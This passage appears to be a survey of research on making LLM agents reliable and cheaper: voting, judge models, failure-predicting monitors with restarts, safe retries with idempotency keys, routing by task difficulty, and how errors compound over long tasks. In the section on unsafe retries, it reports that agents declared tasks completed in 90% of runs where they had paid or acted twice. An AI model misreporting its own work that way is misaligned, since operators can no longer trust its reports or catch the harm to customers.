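A majority vote misses a right answer that the model rarely gives. On the mathematics problems, voting among Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers levelled off near 43% correct, although the model produced at least one right answer to 98% of the problems. A trained scorer doesn't always do better. In Iyengar's comparison, one scorer picked right answers to 86–93% of the problems in another mathematics set, but to only about 43% of a set of hard science questions. A single yes-or-no verdict from a judge model did better on the science questions.

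### Stopping a bad run and starting again

Running every attempt to the end takes a lot of compute. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) use much less by doing one run at a time. A monitor stops a run that looks likely to fail, and the same model starts again. The researchers tested this on SWE-bench Verified, with up to 100 steps per run.

The monitor is a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. It reads the bug report, the last eight steps and the latest step that changed the code. Because it doesn't use token probabilities, it also works with closed models. A monitor with 4 billion parameters was no better.

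A run's final result gives little information about when the run went wrong, so the researchers added intermediate test results to the training data. They replayed each run's commands and tested the code after each edit. They trained the monitor to predict whether the run would succeed and what share of the tests broken by the bug now passed. They also trained it to rank successful runs above failed runs of the same bug at a similar stage, so that it couldn't rely only on how hard the bug was.

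The monitor raises no alarm in the first 20 steps, when its scores are too noisy. After that, it raises an alarm only when it has several warnings, based on predicted success, estimated progress and the share of the step limit already used. The developer sets a false-alarm budget, the share of otherwise successful runs that the monitor may stop.

With a 5% budget, a monitor trained only on runs by Qwen3.6-27B saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens across four models, including the closed model Gemini 3 Flash. On Qwen3.6-27B itself, it caught 30.5% of failing runs and saved 20.4% of tokens. Stopping runs based only on their length saved 11.4%.

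A 5% budget stops too few runs for restarts to make much difference. With a 25% budget, restarting raised the share of bugs that Qwen3.6-27B fixed from 66.6% to 71.8%. A cold restart, which throws away everything from the stopped run, reached only 66.8%. The test covered five runs on each of 100 bugs, and the published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Without the alarm, the run would have | Runs stopped | After a cold restart | After a restart with the old edits |
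|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 114 | 23 succeeded | 33 succeeded |
| Succeeded | 80 | 22 failed | 7 failed |
| Net change in successes | 194 | +1 | +26 |

The cold restart rescued only 20% of the failing runs, although the model normally fixes two thirds of bugs, because most of the failing runs were on hard bugs. The restart also lost nearly as many good runs as it rescued bad ones, which a later section examines.

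#### What the new run inherits

In the new run, the agent can use the old run's code edits but can't see the reasoning behind them. Wang and colleagues found that a written summary of the failed attempt tended to make the model repeat the same mistaken approach. The agent can judge edits more easily on their own, by reading them and running the tests. The system provides them as a patch, labelled unverified and switched off at the start, which the agent can inspect, apply or remove. Ganz and colleagues saw a similar benefit when a strong model was given a cheap model's edits without the record of its work.

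After an alarm, the system lets the old run finish its next edit, then stops it once five steps pass without another edit. Stopping immediately often left a half-finished patch, and 18.8% of the wrongly stopped runs ended in failure, compared with 8.8% when the system waited.

Even after the savings from early stopping, restarting with edits used 43.8% more tokens than single runs, while the cold restart used 18.2% more. With a 10% false-alarm budget, the improvement was smaller, at 3.2 points, and token use was 30.3% higher. Some of the advantage of restarting with edits over a cold restart may come from using more tokens, and a fairer test would give both methods the same number. The 26 extra successes come from only 100 bugs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

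### Voting on single steps

An agent can also repeat one step several times before it moves on. This takes less compute than repeating the whole run, and it can remove an error before later steps build on it.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong would typically fail after about 1,000 moves.

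Their system makes a separate model call for each move. The model receives the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns the next move and the new position. The system repeats the call until one answer is m votes ahead of every other. In the worst case all the wrong answers agree with each other, and the right answer then wins with probability

p^m / (p^m + (1 − p)^m).

If p is 0.99, a lead of three votes gives a wrong result about once in a million steps, and a lead of four about once in 100 million. For a 90% chance of a perfect run at the same p, a task with 1,000 steps needs a lead of two and one with a million steps needs a lead of four, because the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The researchers used a lead of three with GPT-4.1-mini, a small and inexpensive model, and the system made every move correctly.

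Several features of the task made this possible:

- The prompt contained a complete strategy, so the model only had to carry it out.
- Each step was small and depended only on the position and the previous move.
- Each step had one right answer in a fixed format, so a program could count votes by exact matching.
- Errors were rare and mostly independent. In two trials on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times.

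Meyerson and colleagues also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Long answers were often a sign of confusion, and removing suspect answers reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong. Even so, one step needed 18 rounds of voting because the model kept giving the same kinds of wrong answer.

#### Steps that go wrong every time

Voting makes results worse when the model is usually wrong. If each attempt has a 40% chance of being right and the wrong answers agree, voting until one answer leads by three reduces the chance of a right result to 23%.

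Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps like this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces. Most moves were easy, but at larger sizes the model o4-mini got a few of them wrong more than half the time. With 11 pieces on each side, voting raised the share of puzzles solved from 14% to 76%. With 12, the share solved with voting was only 16%. They then had the model plan eight moves ahead whenever its first answers disagreed, and combined votes from overlapping plans, which raised the share to 56%.

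The hard moves largely differed from model to model. If a model repeats a mistake, switching to another model may therefore work better than voting again, even if the other model is no stronger overall.

For the claims agent, voting would work well for a step such as copying the date of a power cut from a form. It would work less well for the fraud check, because the model may misread the same suspicious detail every time.

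### Checks that share the model's blind spots

A judge built from the same model may miss the errors that model tends to make. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, with no label showing which model had written each answer. Each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. At those odds, a judge that accepts 20% of other models' errors would accept 37% to 68% of its own. In the earlier example, this would lower the share of accepted answers that are right from 88% to between 68% and 79%.

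Checking work in the same conversation makes this worse. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models failed to correct an average of 64.5% of errors in their own output, although they could correct the same errors when a user presented them. A check in a fresh conversation is therefore better, but the medical judges already had fresh conversations and still favoured their own mistakes.

Adding more checks of the same kind helps less than adding independent ones, because the errors that get through the early checks are the most likely to get through the later ones. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, considers a case where half the answers are right at the start, and each check catches 70% of errors and never rejects a right answer. If the checks were independent, 99.8% of the answers that passed five of them would be right. With a correlation of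 0.3 between the checks' verdicts on wrong answers, the figure is 95.3%, and ten checks raise it only to 98.2%. If 5% of errors fool every check, no number of checks can raise the figure above 95.2%.

Using different judge models doesn't always solve the problem. In Iyengar's data, at least six of eight judge models accepted a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems. Using nine judge calls instead of one made almost no difference on those problems, but raised success by up to 4.8 points on the science questions. Evidence that doesn't come from a language model is safer where it exists. For example, the claims agent could look up the power cut in the electricity company's records and recalculate the payout with ordinary code.

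### Actions that are unsafe to repeat

All of this assumes that a failed attempt does no harm. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a program can always remove a failed attempt from an agent's context, but can only partly undo the agent's effects on the world. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on long-running agents and found that only 27 offered any way to roll back.

Suppose the claims agent sends a $180 payment and the connection times out. The bank may already have made the payment, so a retry could pay the customer twice. The agent can guard against this by looking for the payment before trying again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that this check substantially reduced duplicate actions.

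*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) uses 25,930 simulated runs with nine models to show when checking before a retry fails to prevent duplicates. When an action had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the request was still being processed, the check found nothing, and 56% of runs ended with a duplicate. When the network delivered a request twice, 74% of runs ended with a duplicate, because no error appeared and the agent had no reason to check.

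Waiting before checking the result helps if the delay before it appears is short and predictable. When the delay was always 90 seconds, waiting two minutes meant the action happened exactly once in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour achieved this in only 84% of runs.

A better solution is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to a request. The service carries out a request with a given label at most once, so a retry with the same label is harmless. When every service that needed keys accepted them, agents used them in 98% of runs with a fault, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first request or changed it for the retry.

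Without keys, asking a person may be the best option. The strongest models duplicated 28% to 31% of the unprotected actions they could look up, but only 13% of those they couldn't. When they couldn't look an action up, they usually asked the human operator, who could find out what had happened. The agent's own report is a poor substitute for such a check, because agents reported the task as completed in 90% of runs where they had duplicated an action.

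## Decide before the run, by the difficulty of the task

A cold restart fixes few failing runs, mainly because most failing runs are on hard tasks. If task difficulty explains most failures, the best time to choose a model and a budget is before the run starts.

If the firm decides before the run, it doesn't pay for abandoned attempts, the stronger model doesn't start from a weaker one's mistaken reasoning, and nobody has to check whether an abandoned attempt has already made a payment. The drawback is that the router can use only the request itself and perhaps the results of similar past requests.

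### Choosing a model from the request

RouteLLM (Ong et al., 2024), an early example, learned from people's preferences between chatbot answers to choose a strong or a weak model for each query (Paul and Nandy, *AgentRouter*, 2026). An agent's task may need dozens of model calls instead of the single reply a chatbot query needs. DAAO, a 2026 system, gives the whole task a single difficulty score and chooses models to match.

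A router can beat the strongest model's accuracy only if weaker models solve some tasks that the strongest one doesn't. *Scrouting* (NS, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) used published results from three coding benchmarks and found that the strongest model also solved about 94%, 91% and 77% of the tasks that weaker models solved. None of the trained routers tested in the paper solved more tasks than the strongest model did on its own. The main reason to route is therefore to save money, which only requires predicting when a cheaper model will be good enough.

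The paper's own system has a small model explore the code and write roughly a page of notes. A router then picks one of four larger models to fix the bug. The system solved 159 of 266 tasks at $0.23 per solved task, while the best single model solved 158 at $1.27. But always giving the notes to the cheapest of the four models worked just as well, so the saving came from the notes rather than the routing.

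Even when a task's difficulty is known in advance, routing by difficulty may not save much more computing time than trying a small model first. Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026) simulated both methods in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, using recorded runs on 466 bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The router used human estimates of how long each fix would take to send easy bugs to a model with 30 billion parameters and the others to one with 355 billion, which cut computing time by 17.9%. Trying the small model on every bug, and starting again with the large one after a failure or a timeout, cut it by 16.4%. Neither method lost accuracy. The small model tended to finish within the time limit on bugs it could solve, so the timeout was a fair test of whether a bug needed the large one. However, trying the small model first makes users wait longer and requires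 a way to recognise failures that happen before the timeout.

Routers may also do badly because they have too little information about the models. *Agent-as-a-Router* (2026) reports that a language model acting as a router did 15.3% better when its prompt included statistics on how each model had performed on each type of task. An insurer could similarly record how each model performs on each type of claim.

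Paul and Nandy object to using one score for a whole task, because it assigns every step a model strong enough for the hardest step. Their router chooses a model for each step from the step's instructions. In their tests, only 14.2% of steps needed the most expensive class of model. The router cut costs by 71.8% and kept 97.3% of the quality, while DAAO cut costs by 36.2% and kept 98.1%. The comparison probably favors their method slightly, because in the tests the system used the correct answers to detect when a run's final quality was too low, and then repeated the failed steps with the strongest model. This happened in fewer than 4% of runs. The router also works only when the steps are known in advance, so it suits a claims agent with five fixed steps but not a coding agent that chooses its steps as it goes.

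### Predicting how hard a task is

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, borrowed a method from exam design called item response theory. It gives each agent an ability and each task a difficulty, both on the same scale, so that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

They first fitted both numbers to published results. They then trained a linear model to predict the difficulty of a new task from its description, the code repository, the tests and the reference solution. On SWE-bench Verified tasks that the predictor hadn't seen, more information gave better results:

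| What the predictor uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The agent's average success rate only | 0.718 |
| Also the task description | 0.786 |
| Also the repository, tests and solution | 0.841 |
| Difficulty fitted to the actual results | 0.945 |

A router can't read the solution to a bug that nobody has fixed, so 0.841 is too optimistic for routing. The method also worked less well on held-out benchmarks, with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.74.

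The predictor in the top row uses no information about the tasks, so its 0.718 comes from telling strong agents from weak ones. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) found the same problem across 17 agent benchmarks, where giving every task the same difficulty still produced an AUROC of 0.715. They prefer to measure the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. Their best predictor scored 0.399, or 0.225 on a benchmark it hadn't seen. A developer can therefore rank new tasks only roughly, and even that requires results from similar tasks.

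A good difficulty estimate is useful because it gives both p and q. Suppose the weaker model has an ability of 1 and the stronger one an ability of 3:

| Task difficulty | Weaker model (p) | Stronger model (q) | Gain (q − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

If c/L is 0.25, the stronger model is worth its price only on the middle task. The weaker model can handle the easy task, and both models fail on the hardest one, so that task should go to a person or wait. The formula assumes that the stronger model has the better chance on every task, which is roughly what NS and colleagues found for coding.

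A developer can't tell from a task's difficulty whether a larger reasoning budget would help. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) tested two small models on about 40 mathematics problems each, raising the limit on their reasoning from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. The share of problems Ministral-3 solved rose from 0% to 79%, while Gemma-4's share stayed at 10–12%. A developer would have to measure the effect of a larger budget on each model before deciding how much reasoning to allow.

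### A high score without watching the run

A monitor that reads the run should predict failure better than a predictor given only the task. Published monitors often report AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94, which seems high enough to act on. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of this performance comes from recognising hard tasks.

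They begin with two bugs from the Django web framework. The same agent tried each bug ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor ignores the runs and gives every attempt at the easier bug a risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the harder one a risk of 0.9. There are ten failures and ten successes, which make 100 pairs:

- In 81 pairs, the failure is on the harder bug and the success on the easier one, so the predictor ranks them correctly.
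- In 18 pairs, both runs are on the same bug and have the same score. These ties count as half, which adds 9.
- In one pair, the failure is on the easier bug and the success on the harder one, so the predictor is wrong.

The AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, but the within-task AUROC is exactly 0.50, so the predictor does no better than chance at identifying which attempts at either bug will fail.

Pooled AUROC, which compares runs from all the tasks together, is a weighted average:

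pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × AUROC between different tasks or models,

where w is the share of pairs in which the same model attempts the same task. In the Django example w is 18%, but it shrinks quickly as the number of tasks grows. In one set of 500 tasks with ten attempts each, it was about 0.07%. At that weight, going from guessing to perfect prediction within every task would raise the pooled AUROC by only about 0.0003. A developer who looks at the pooled figure could never see the improvement.

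Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then trained predictors on the opening turns of recorded runs from three collections. They compared them with a reference score that ignores the current run and uses only how often the same model failed in its other attempts at the task:

| Recorded runs | Agent models | Failure rate in other attempts, pooled | Predictor reading the run, pooled | Predictor reading the run, within-task |
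|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent: 80,036 coding runs | Three Llama-3 models | 0.945 | 0.64–0.69 | 0.52–0.54 |
| SWE-rebench: 67,074 coding runs | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 0.974 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.49–0.50 |
| LiveClawBench: 6,834 assistant runs | 17 models | 0.894 | 0.73–0.75 | 0.50–0.54 |

The SWE-agent figures are for the first two to five turns. The reference score easily beats the predictors on the pooled measure, although by design it is no better than guessing within a task. It requires earlier attempts at the same task, which a firm won't have for a new claim. But the difficulty level and subject area that LiveClawBench assigns to each task are known in advance, and they gave a pooled AUROC of 0.826, higher than that of the predictor that used data from the run.

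### How early a run shows signs of failing

The weak results might have been specific to these predictors, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested monitors built by other researchers. One was *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which stops a run once a classifier is confident of the result. Shi and colleagues report that it saves 13% to 26% of steps and predicts 89% to 97% of outcomes correctly. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested it on SWE-rebench, its pooled AUROC was up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything. Its within-task AUROC was 0.49–0.52 after one step and below 0.58 at the end of the run.

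EarlyEval is meant to make benchmarks cheaper by estimating an agent's overall score, and recognising hard tasks is a good way to do that. Relying on task difficulty would be a serious fault in a monitor that decides which customer's run to stop.

They also rebuilt Automata, a monitor with a published AUROC of 0.799 on complete SWE-agent runs, and got 0.806. After one turn, its within-task AUROC was 0.507. Its creators had measured early performance after 25% of each run, a point that can be identified only once the run has finished. Failing runs differ in length from successful ones, so this cutoff depends partly on the outcome, which explains part of the monitor's apparent early success. The AUROC was 0.630 at the 25% mark and 0.566 after a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run.

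Probes of two open models' internal activations, which might contain warnings that the text doesn't, did little or no better than chance at predicting which attempts at a coding task would fail. Each model made ten attempts at each of 500 tasks, and within-task AUROCs averaged about 0.51 in the first ten turns, where 0.5 is chance. For one of the models, the results rule out an AUROC of 0.554 or more, but not a small signal of around 0.53.

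Bulut had already found this pattern in mathematical reasoning, using 128 problems with 256 attempts at each. A probe on the first four tokens of an answer had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, but only 0.496, about chance, when comparing attempts at the same problem. The pooled figure also fell close to chance by the sixteenth token, which suggests that the probe was detecting traces of the question that soon faded. An early signal did identify bad attempts on three of the 22 problems with enough failures to study, but on two of those three the model answered with almost no reasoning.

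Warning signs got stronger as SWE-agent runs went on. Among runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Among runs still going at 20 turns, it was 0.653. On SWE-rebench, where the agent used a stronger model, the AUROC stayed at chance throughout the first 20 turns.

Failures also seem harder to spot in stronger models. After ten turns, the within-task AUROC was 0.636 for the smallest Llama model and 0.569 for the largest. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, the weakest had an AUROC of 0.832 and the two strongest had 0.490 and 0.444. The LiveClawBench figures are rough because there are only about 60 same-task pairs per model, and a score below 0.5 is probably noise. But the overall trend was clear enough, with a correlation of −0.66 between AUROC and capability. This may be because weak models fail in obvious ways, such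 as repeating a broken command, while strong ones produce sensible-looking work with a mistake in it.

### Spending a fixed budget

To test whether this affects decisions, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a limit on total tokens. At each turn, a policy chooses a task and receives the result and token count of a randomly selected recorded run of that task. The aim is to solve as many different tasks as possible before the tokens run out.

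The simplest policy takes the tasks in rotation. A fixed ranking orders them by another model's success rate on each task, divided by what an attempt costs. An adaptive policy starts from the same information and revises its estimates after each attempt. With two million tokens for Qwen3.6-35B on 500 coding tasks, the results were:

| Policy | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Tasks in rotation | 53 |
| Adaptive choice | 162 |
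| Fixed ranking from another model | 167 |
| Ranking with the true success rates | 173 |

Knowing which tasks are easy more than triples the number solved. The two models' success rates across tasks were closely correlated (0.86), so one model's results could be used to estimate how difficult each task would be for the other. But on SWE-rebench, using estimates from different models solved slightly fewer tasks than starting with no information (46 against 53).

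They then added a monitor that could stop a run after five turns, and tested it on 250 tasks with the other model, Laguna-XS.2. Adding the monitor to the adaptive policy reduced the number of tasks solved by 0.6 to 4.2, depending on the budget, but none of these differences was statistically clear. Using the monitor without choosing among tasks solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than the adaptive policy, and was no better than taking the tasks in rotation. The test also favored the monitor, because a stopped run used no more of the budget.

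Finally, they simulated better monitors to see how good one would have to be for early stopping to help. Stopping runs after five turns began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, and about 0.93 with five million. The early monitors they had tested reached only 0.50–0.55. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor didn't help with budgets of two to ten million tokens.

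These AUROCs are easier to judge as false alarm rates. Suppose a monitor's scores follow bell curves of equal width for failed and successful runs of a task, and the developer sets the threshold to catch half of the failures. With an AUROC of 0.55, the monitor would also stop 43% of the successful runs. At 0.84 it would stop 8% of them, and at 0.93 about 2%.

### What each decision needs to know

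The cost rule explains why task difficulty is enough for some decisions and useless for others. Escalating is worthwhile when p < q − c/L. Suppose the agent knows only the type of claim, and for this type its own model is right 60% of the time and a stronger model 90% of the time. Handing these claims to the stronger model raises average accuracy by 30 percentage points, even if the agent can't tell which of its own attempts have gone wrong.

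If the fallback is another attempt by the same model, q is also 60%. The condition becomes 0.60 < 0.60 − c/L, which is never true when c is positive. A retry makes sense only if evidence about this attempt lowers its estimated chance of success below the model's usual 60%, or below 55% when c/L is 0.05. A failed test can easily lower it that far, but a monitor with a within-task AUROC of 0.52 rarely will.

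A monitor that has only learned to recognise hard tasks can still help choose a stronger model, but it shouldn't decide when to stop a run and retry with the same model. Difficulty alone can justify some decisions to give up altogether. A firm may reasonably abandon a task that is too hard for every model it has, and it doesn't need to watch a run to know that.

This may also help explain why a short exploration can improve routing even though early warning signs are weak. The first few turns give Son and colleagues' router information mostly about the task, such as the file structure and how far the agent has to search. That information can show that the bug needs a stronger model without showing that the cheap model has made a mistake.

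### The case for later monitors

Defenders of monitoring can reply that five turns is too soon. Wang and colleagues built a monitor that waits 20 steps and was trained partly on pairs of good and bad runs on the same bug. It does seem to use what happens in the run. With false alarms limited to 15%, it caught 58.1% of failing runs, but only 44.9% when the researchers removed the recent steps from its input.

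But 44.9% is still most of the original figure, and a rule based only on the length of the run caught 40.7%. Wang and colleagues also pooled all 100 test bugs when measuring these shares, so some of the monitor's success could come from recognising hard bugs. Training a predictor directly on same-task pairs doesn't seem to be enough to make early signs useful either. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did this, the predictor's within-task AUROC after five turns was 0.547.

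Agents that use websites may give clearer signs. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that counts repeated actions, loops and errors. It also asks the agent ten times at each step what it intends to do, and measures how much the answers differ. The monitor was trained to recognise when a run has passed the first serious mistake that the agent never corrects. A second language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, found these mistakes in the finished runs.

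Monitors trained only on final results treat the sensible early steps of a failed run as a failure. At a risk threshold of 0.5, they stopped 87% to 93% of successful runs, compared with about 28% for monitors trained on the new labels. Across two sets of web tasks and five agent models, the combined monitor's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.85. The best versions caught about 44% of failing runs after the mistake had happened, and also stopped 20% of successful ones.

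These AUROCs are also pooled across tasks, and a within-task AUROC can't be calculated because there was only about one run per model and task. Some of the score may come from telling late steps from early ones, since only later steps can follow a mistake. Pan and colleagues also chose the thresholds on the same runs they used to measure the catch rate, which makes it look somewhat better than it would be in use. Still, their monitor looks for mistakes that have already happened, which is easier than predicting them.

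*Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (Mavi, Jaroria and Sun, 2025) gives some support for this. In conversations averaging 13.5 questions, a trained scorer had an AUROC of 0.95 for spotting errors when it checked each answer separately, against 0.69 when it scored the whole conversation at once. The advantage was smaller on school mathematics (0.91 against 0.84), and one of the other scorers did much worse when scoring step by step. The paper doesn't compare attempts at the same task either.

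The replay has limits, some of which Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues acknowledge. It rewards a policy for skipping difficult tasks, but an insurer has to deal with every claim. It assumes that the agent knows when it has solved a task, and it takes the average cost of each task from runs that a new deployment wouldn't have. It also counts a stopped run as a complete loss, whereas Wang and colleagues got most of their improvement by keeping the edits from stopped runs. The replay can only use runs that the same model has already made, so it can't show what would have happened if a stronger model or a person had taken over partway through. The 0.84–0.93 requirement therefore applies to stopping runs early to save tokens for other attempts, and a monitor that calls for help might be useful at a lower score.

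## Do errors multiply along the pipeline?

Estimating risk at every step costs money even when the estimates are good. The usual reason to do it is that errors compound, so a small error rate at each step ruins a long task. *Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a drug-discovery agent designed on the assumption that errors accumulate multiplicatively. If the agent picks the wrong form of a protein in the first stage, hours of later computation are worthless. That is a good reason to check the first stage, but it doesn't show that errors multiply in general.

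### The product rule

If each of n steps is right with probability p, the chance that all of them are right is p^n. With p = 0.95, a 20-step task succeeds only 36% of the time. With p = 0.99, it succeeds 82% of the time, and the success rate doesn't drop below half until a task has 69 steps.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to ask how long a task can be before the success rate falls to s. The answer is

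number of steps = ln(s) / ln(p).

An agent with 99% accuracy per step can complete a 69-step task about half the time, and at 99.9% accuracy it can complete a 693-step task just as often. That improvement of less than one percentage point would hardly show on a test of single questions, but it makes tasks ten times as long feasible at the same success rate.

The rule makes three assumptions, and real pipelines can violate all of them.

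The first assumption is that errors are independent. Suppose half of all claims are easy, with 99% accuracy at each step, and half are hard, with 91%. The average is still 95%, but the agent gets all 20 steps right on 82% of the easy claims and 15% of the hard ones. That is 48% overall, compared with 36% if errors were independent. The second assumption is that nothing corrects an error. The third is that every step must be right for the outcome to be right, but an agent that misreads a customer's phone number may still pay the right amount.

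(These are true success rates. Multiplying a model's confidence scores brings in the errors in those scores as well.)

### Adding repair

A simple model drops the second assumption. At any point the agent's work so far is either right or wrong. If it is right, it stays right after the next step 95% of the time. If it is wrong, the next step repairs it 30% of the time. Writing r for the chance that the work is right,

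next r = 0.95r + 0.30(1 − r).

The share of correct runs levels off at r = 0.30/(0.30 + 0.05), or about 86%, because at that point each further step breaks as many runs as it repairs.

| Steps | No repair | 5% chance of repair at each step | 30% chance of repair at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 80% | 87% |
| 10 | 60% | 67% | 86% |
| 20 | 36% | 56% | 86% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 50% | 86% |

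With even a 5% chance of repair at each step, a 100-step run has a 50% chance of success, whereas the product rule predicts almost certain failure. In the 30% column, halving the error rate or doubling the repair rate raises the long-run success rate from 86% to 92%, so a developer can choose whichever is easier.

The product rule still applies to irreversible errors. If an agent has a 1% chance at each step of making one, such as paying the wrong person, its chance of having made none is 82% after 20 steps and 37% after 100, however good it is at fixing its other mistakes.

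### Which step to strengthen

A different pipeline from the claims agent's might have five steps that are right 99%, 97%, 90%, 98% and 95% of the time. By the product rule, it would succeed 80% of the time. Using a better model to raise the third step's accuracy to 97% would increase the pipeline's success rate to 87%, while raising the fifth step's to 97% would increase it to only 82%.

The third step is the better choice mainly because it has more room to improve. One extra percentage point there adds 0.9 points to the pipeline's success rate, compared with 0.8 at the first step. The gain also depends on q. If the third step is hard for the better model too, and it reaches only 92%, the pipeline's success rate rises to 82%, no higher than it would from strengthening the fifth step.

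Repair can change which steps contribute most to the final errors. Suppose the fourth step repairs 80% of the third step's errors by comparing its output with another record. All of the fifth step's errors still reach the customer because no step follows it.

| Change | Success with no repair | Success if the fourth step repairs 80% of the third step's errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 87.6% |
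| Third step lifted to 97% | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Fifth step lifted to 97% | 82.2% | 89.5% |

With repair, the fifth step is the better place to spend money, although the third step still makes twice as many errors.

In the cost rule, this difference appears in L, the loss from an error at a given step:

L = (chance that the error gets through × cost of a wrong result) + (chance that a later step catches it × cost of the repair).

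If a wrong result costs $200 and nothing would catch the error, the expected loss from an error, L, is $200. If a later step catches 80% of such errors and each repair costs $10, L is 0.2 × $200 + 0.8 × $10 = $48. For a reviewer who costs $12 and is right 97% of the time, this lowers the threshold for asking from 0.91 to 0.97 − 12/48 = 0.72. An agent that is 90% likely to be right should ask in the first case and carry on in the second.

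*Agentic Routing* (2026) makes a similar point about training routers. It defines a router's loss by the result of the whole task, because a later step can correct a weak one and a cheap step can force expensive corrections. Training on right-or-wrong labels for each step would miss both effects.

### Steps that get harder in longer tasks

Sinha and colleagues tested whether p stays constant, using a task that needs no planning. The model gets a list of words, each with a number attached. At each turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best Qwen3 or Gemma3 model tested, with 32 billion parameters, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

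To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's history to control how many of its earlier answers were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect, so length alone was not much of a problem for them. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. A language model tends to continue the pattern in its context, including a pattern of mistakes.

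This effect can't lower the chance of an error-free run, because such a run has no mistakes in its history. It makes the first error more harmful, because later steps become more likely to go wrong. For a model that shows this effect, L is higher at early steps than the product rule implies.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Removing the history also reduced it in models that don't reason. Most current agents use reasoning models, so the effect is now weaker evidence that errors lead to more errors. Reasoning also made the models much more reliable. In a single turn, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers correctly at least 80% of the time. If its errors were independent, that would be about one error per 10,000 steps.

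Reasoning models can still be less accurate on the same steps when those steps belong to a longer task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave Qwen3-8B 100 chains of small calculations in which each result feeds the next. One version of each chain had 24 steps, and the other had the same 24 followed by 24 more. Zhao ran each version eight times. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one.

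The difference appeared in all four experiments that Zhao registered in advance. It was 9.5 to 15.5 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 31.5 points for gpt-oss-20b on chains of 48 and 96 steps. In one experiment, steps 19 to 24 went wrong 1.8% of the time when they were the end of the task and 13.4% when the task continued.

Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer list of numbers in the prompt, although the list added only 144 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer list accounted for about half of the effect.

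The model did even worse on the second half of a long chain. In the first experiment, its success rate over all 48 steps was 49.5 points lower than the product rule predicted from each chain's success rate on the first 24. But when Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the error rate returned to that of a short chain.

These results come from two open models on an artificial puzzle, so the effect sizes may not carry over to agents. Still, a developer who tests a step on its own may overestimate p for that step in a long run, and the remedy may be to split the run at a verified result instead of buying a stronger model. Meyerson and colleagues' million-step system split its run at every move, giving each one its own short prompt.

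### What the time-horizon curves can show

The largest collection of data on task length comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve. This is the product rule with minutes in place of steps. Under this model, an agent has a half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the agent's chance of success. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

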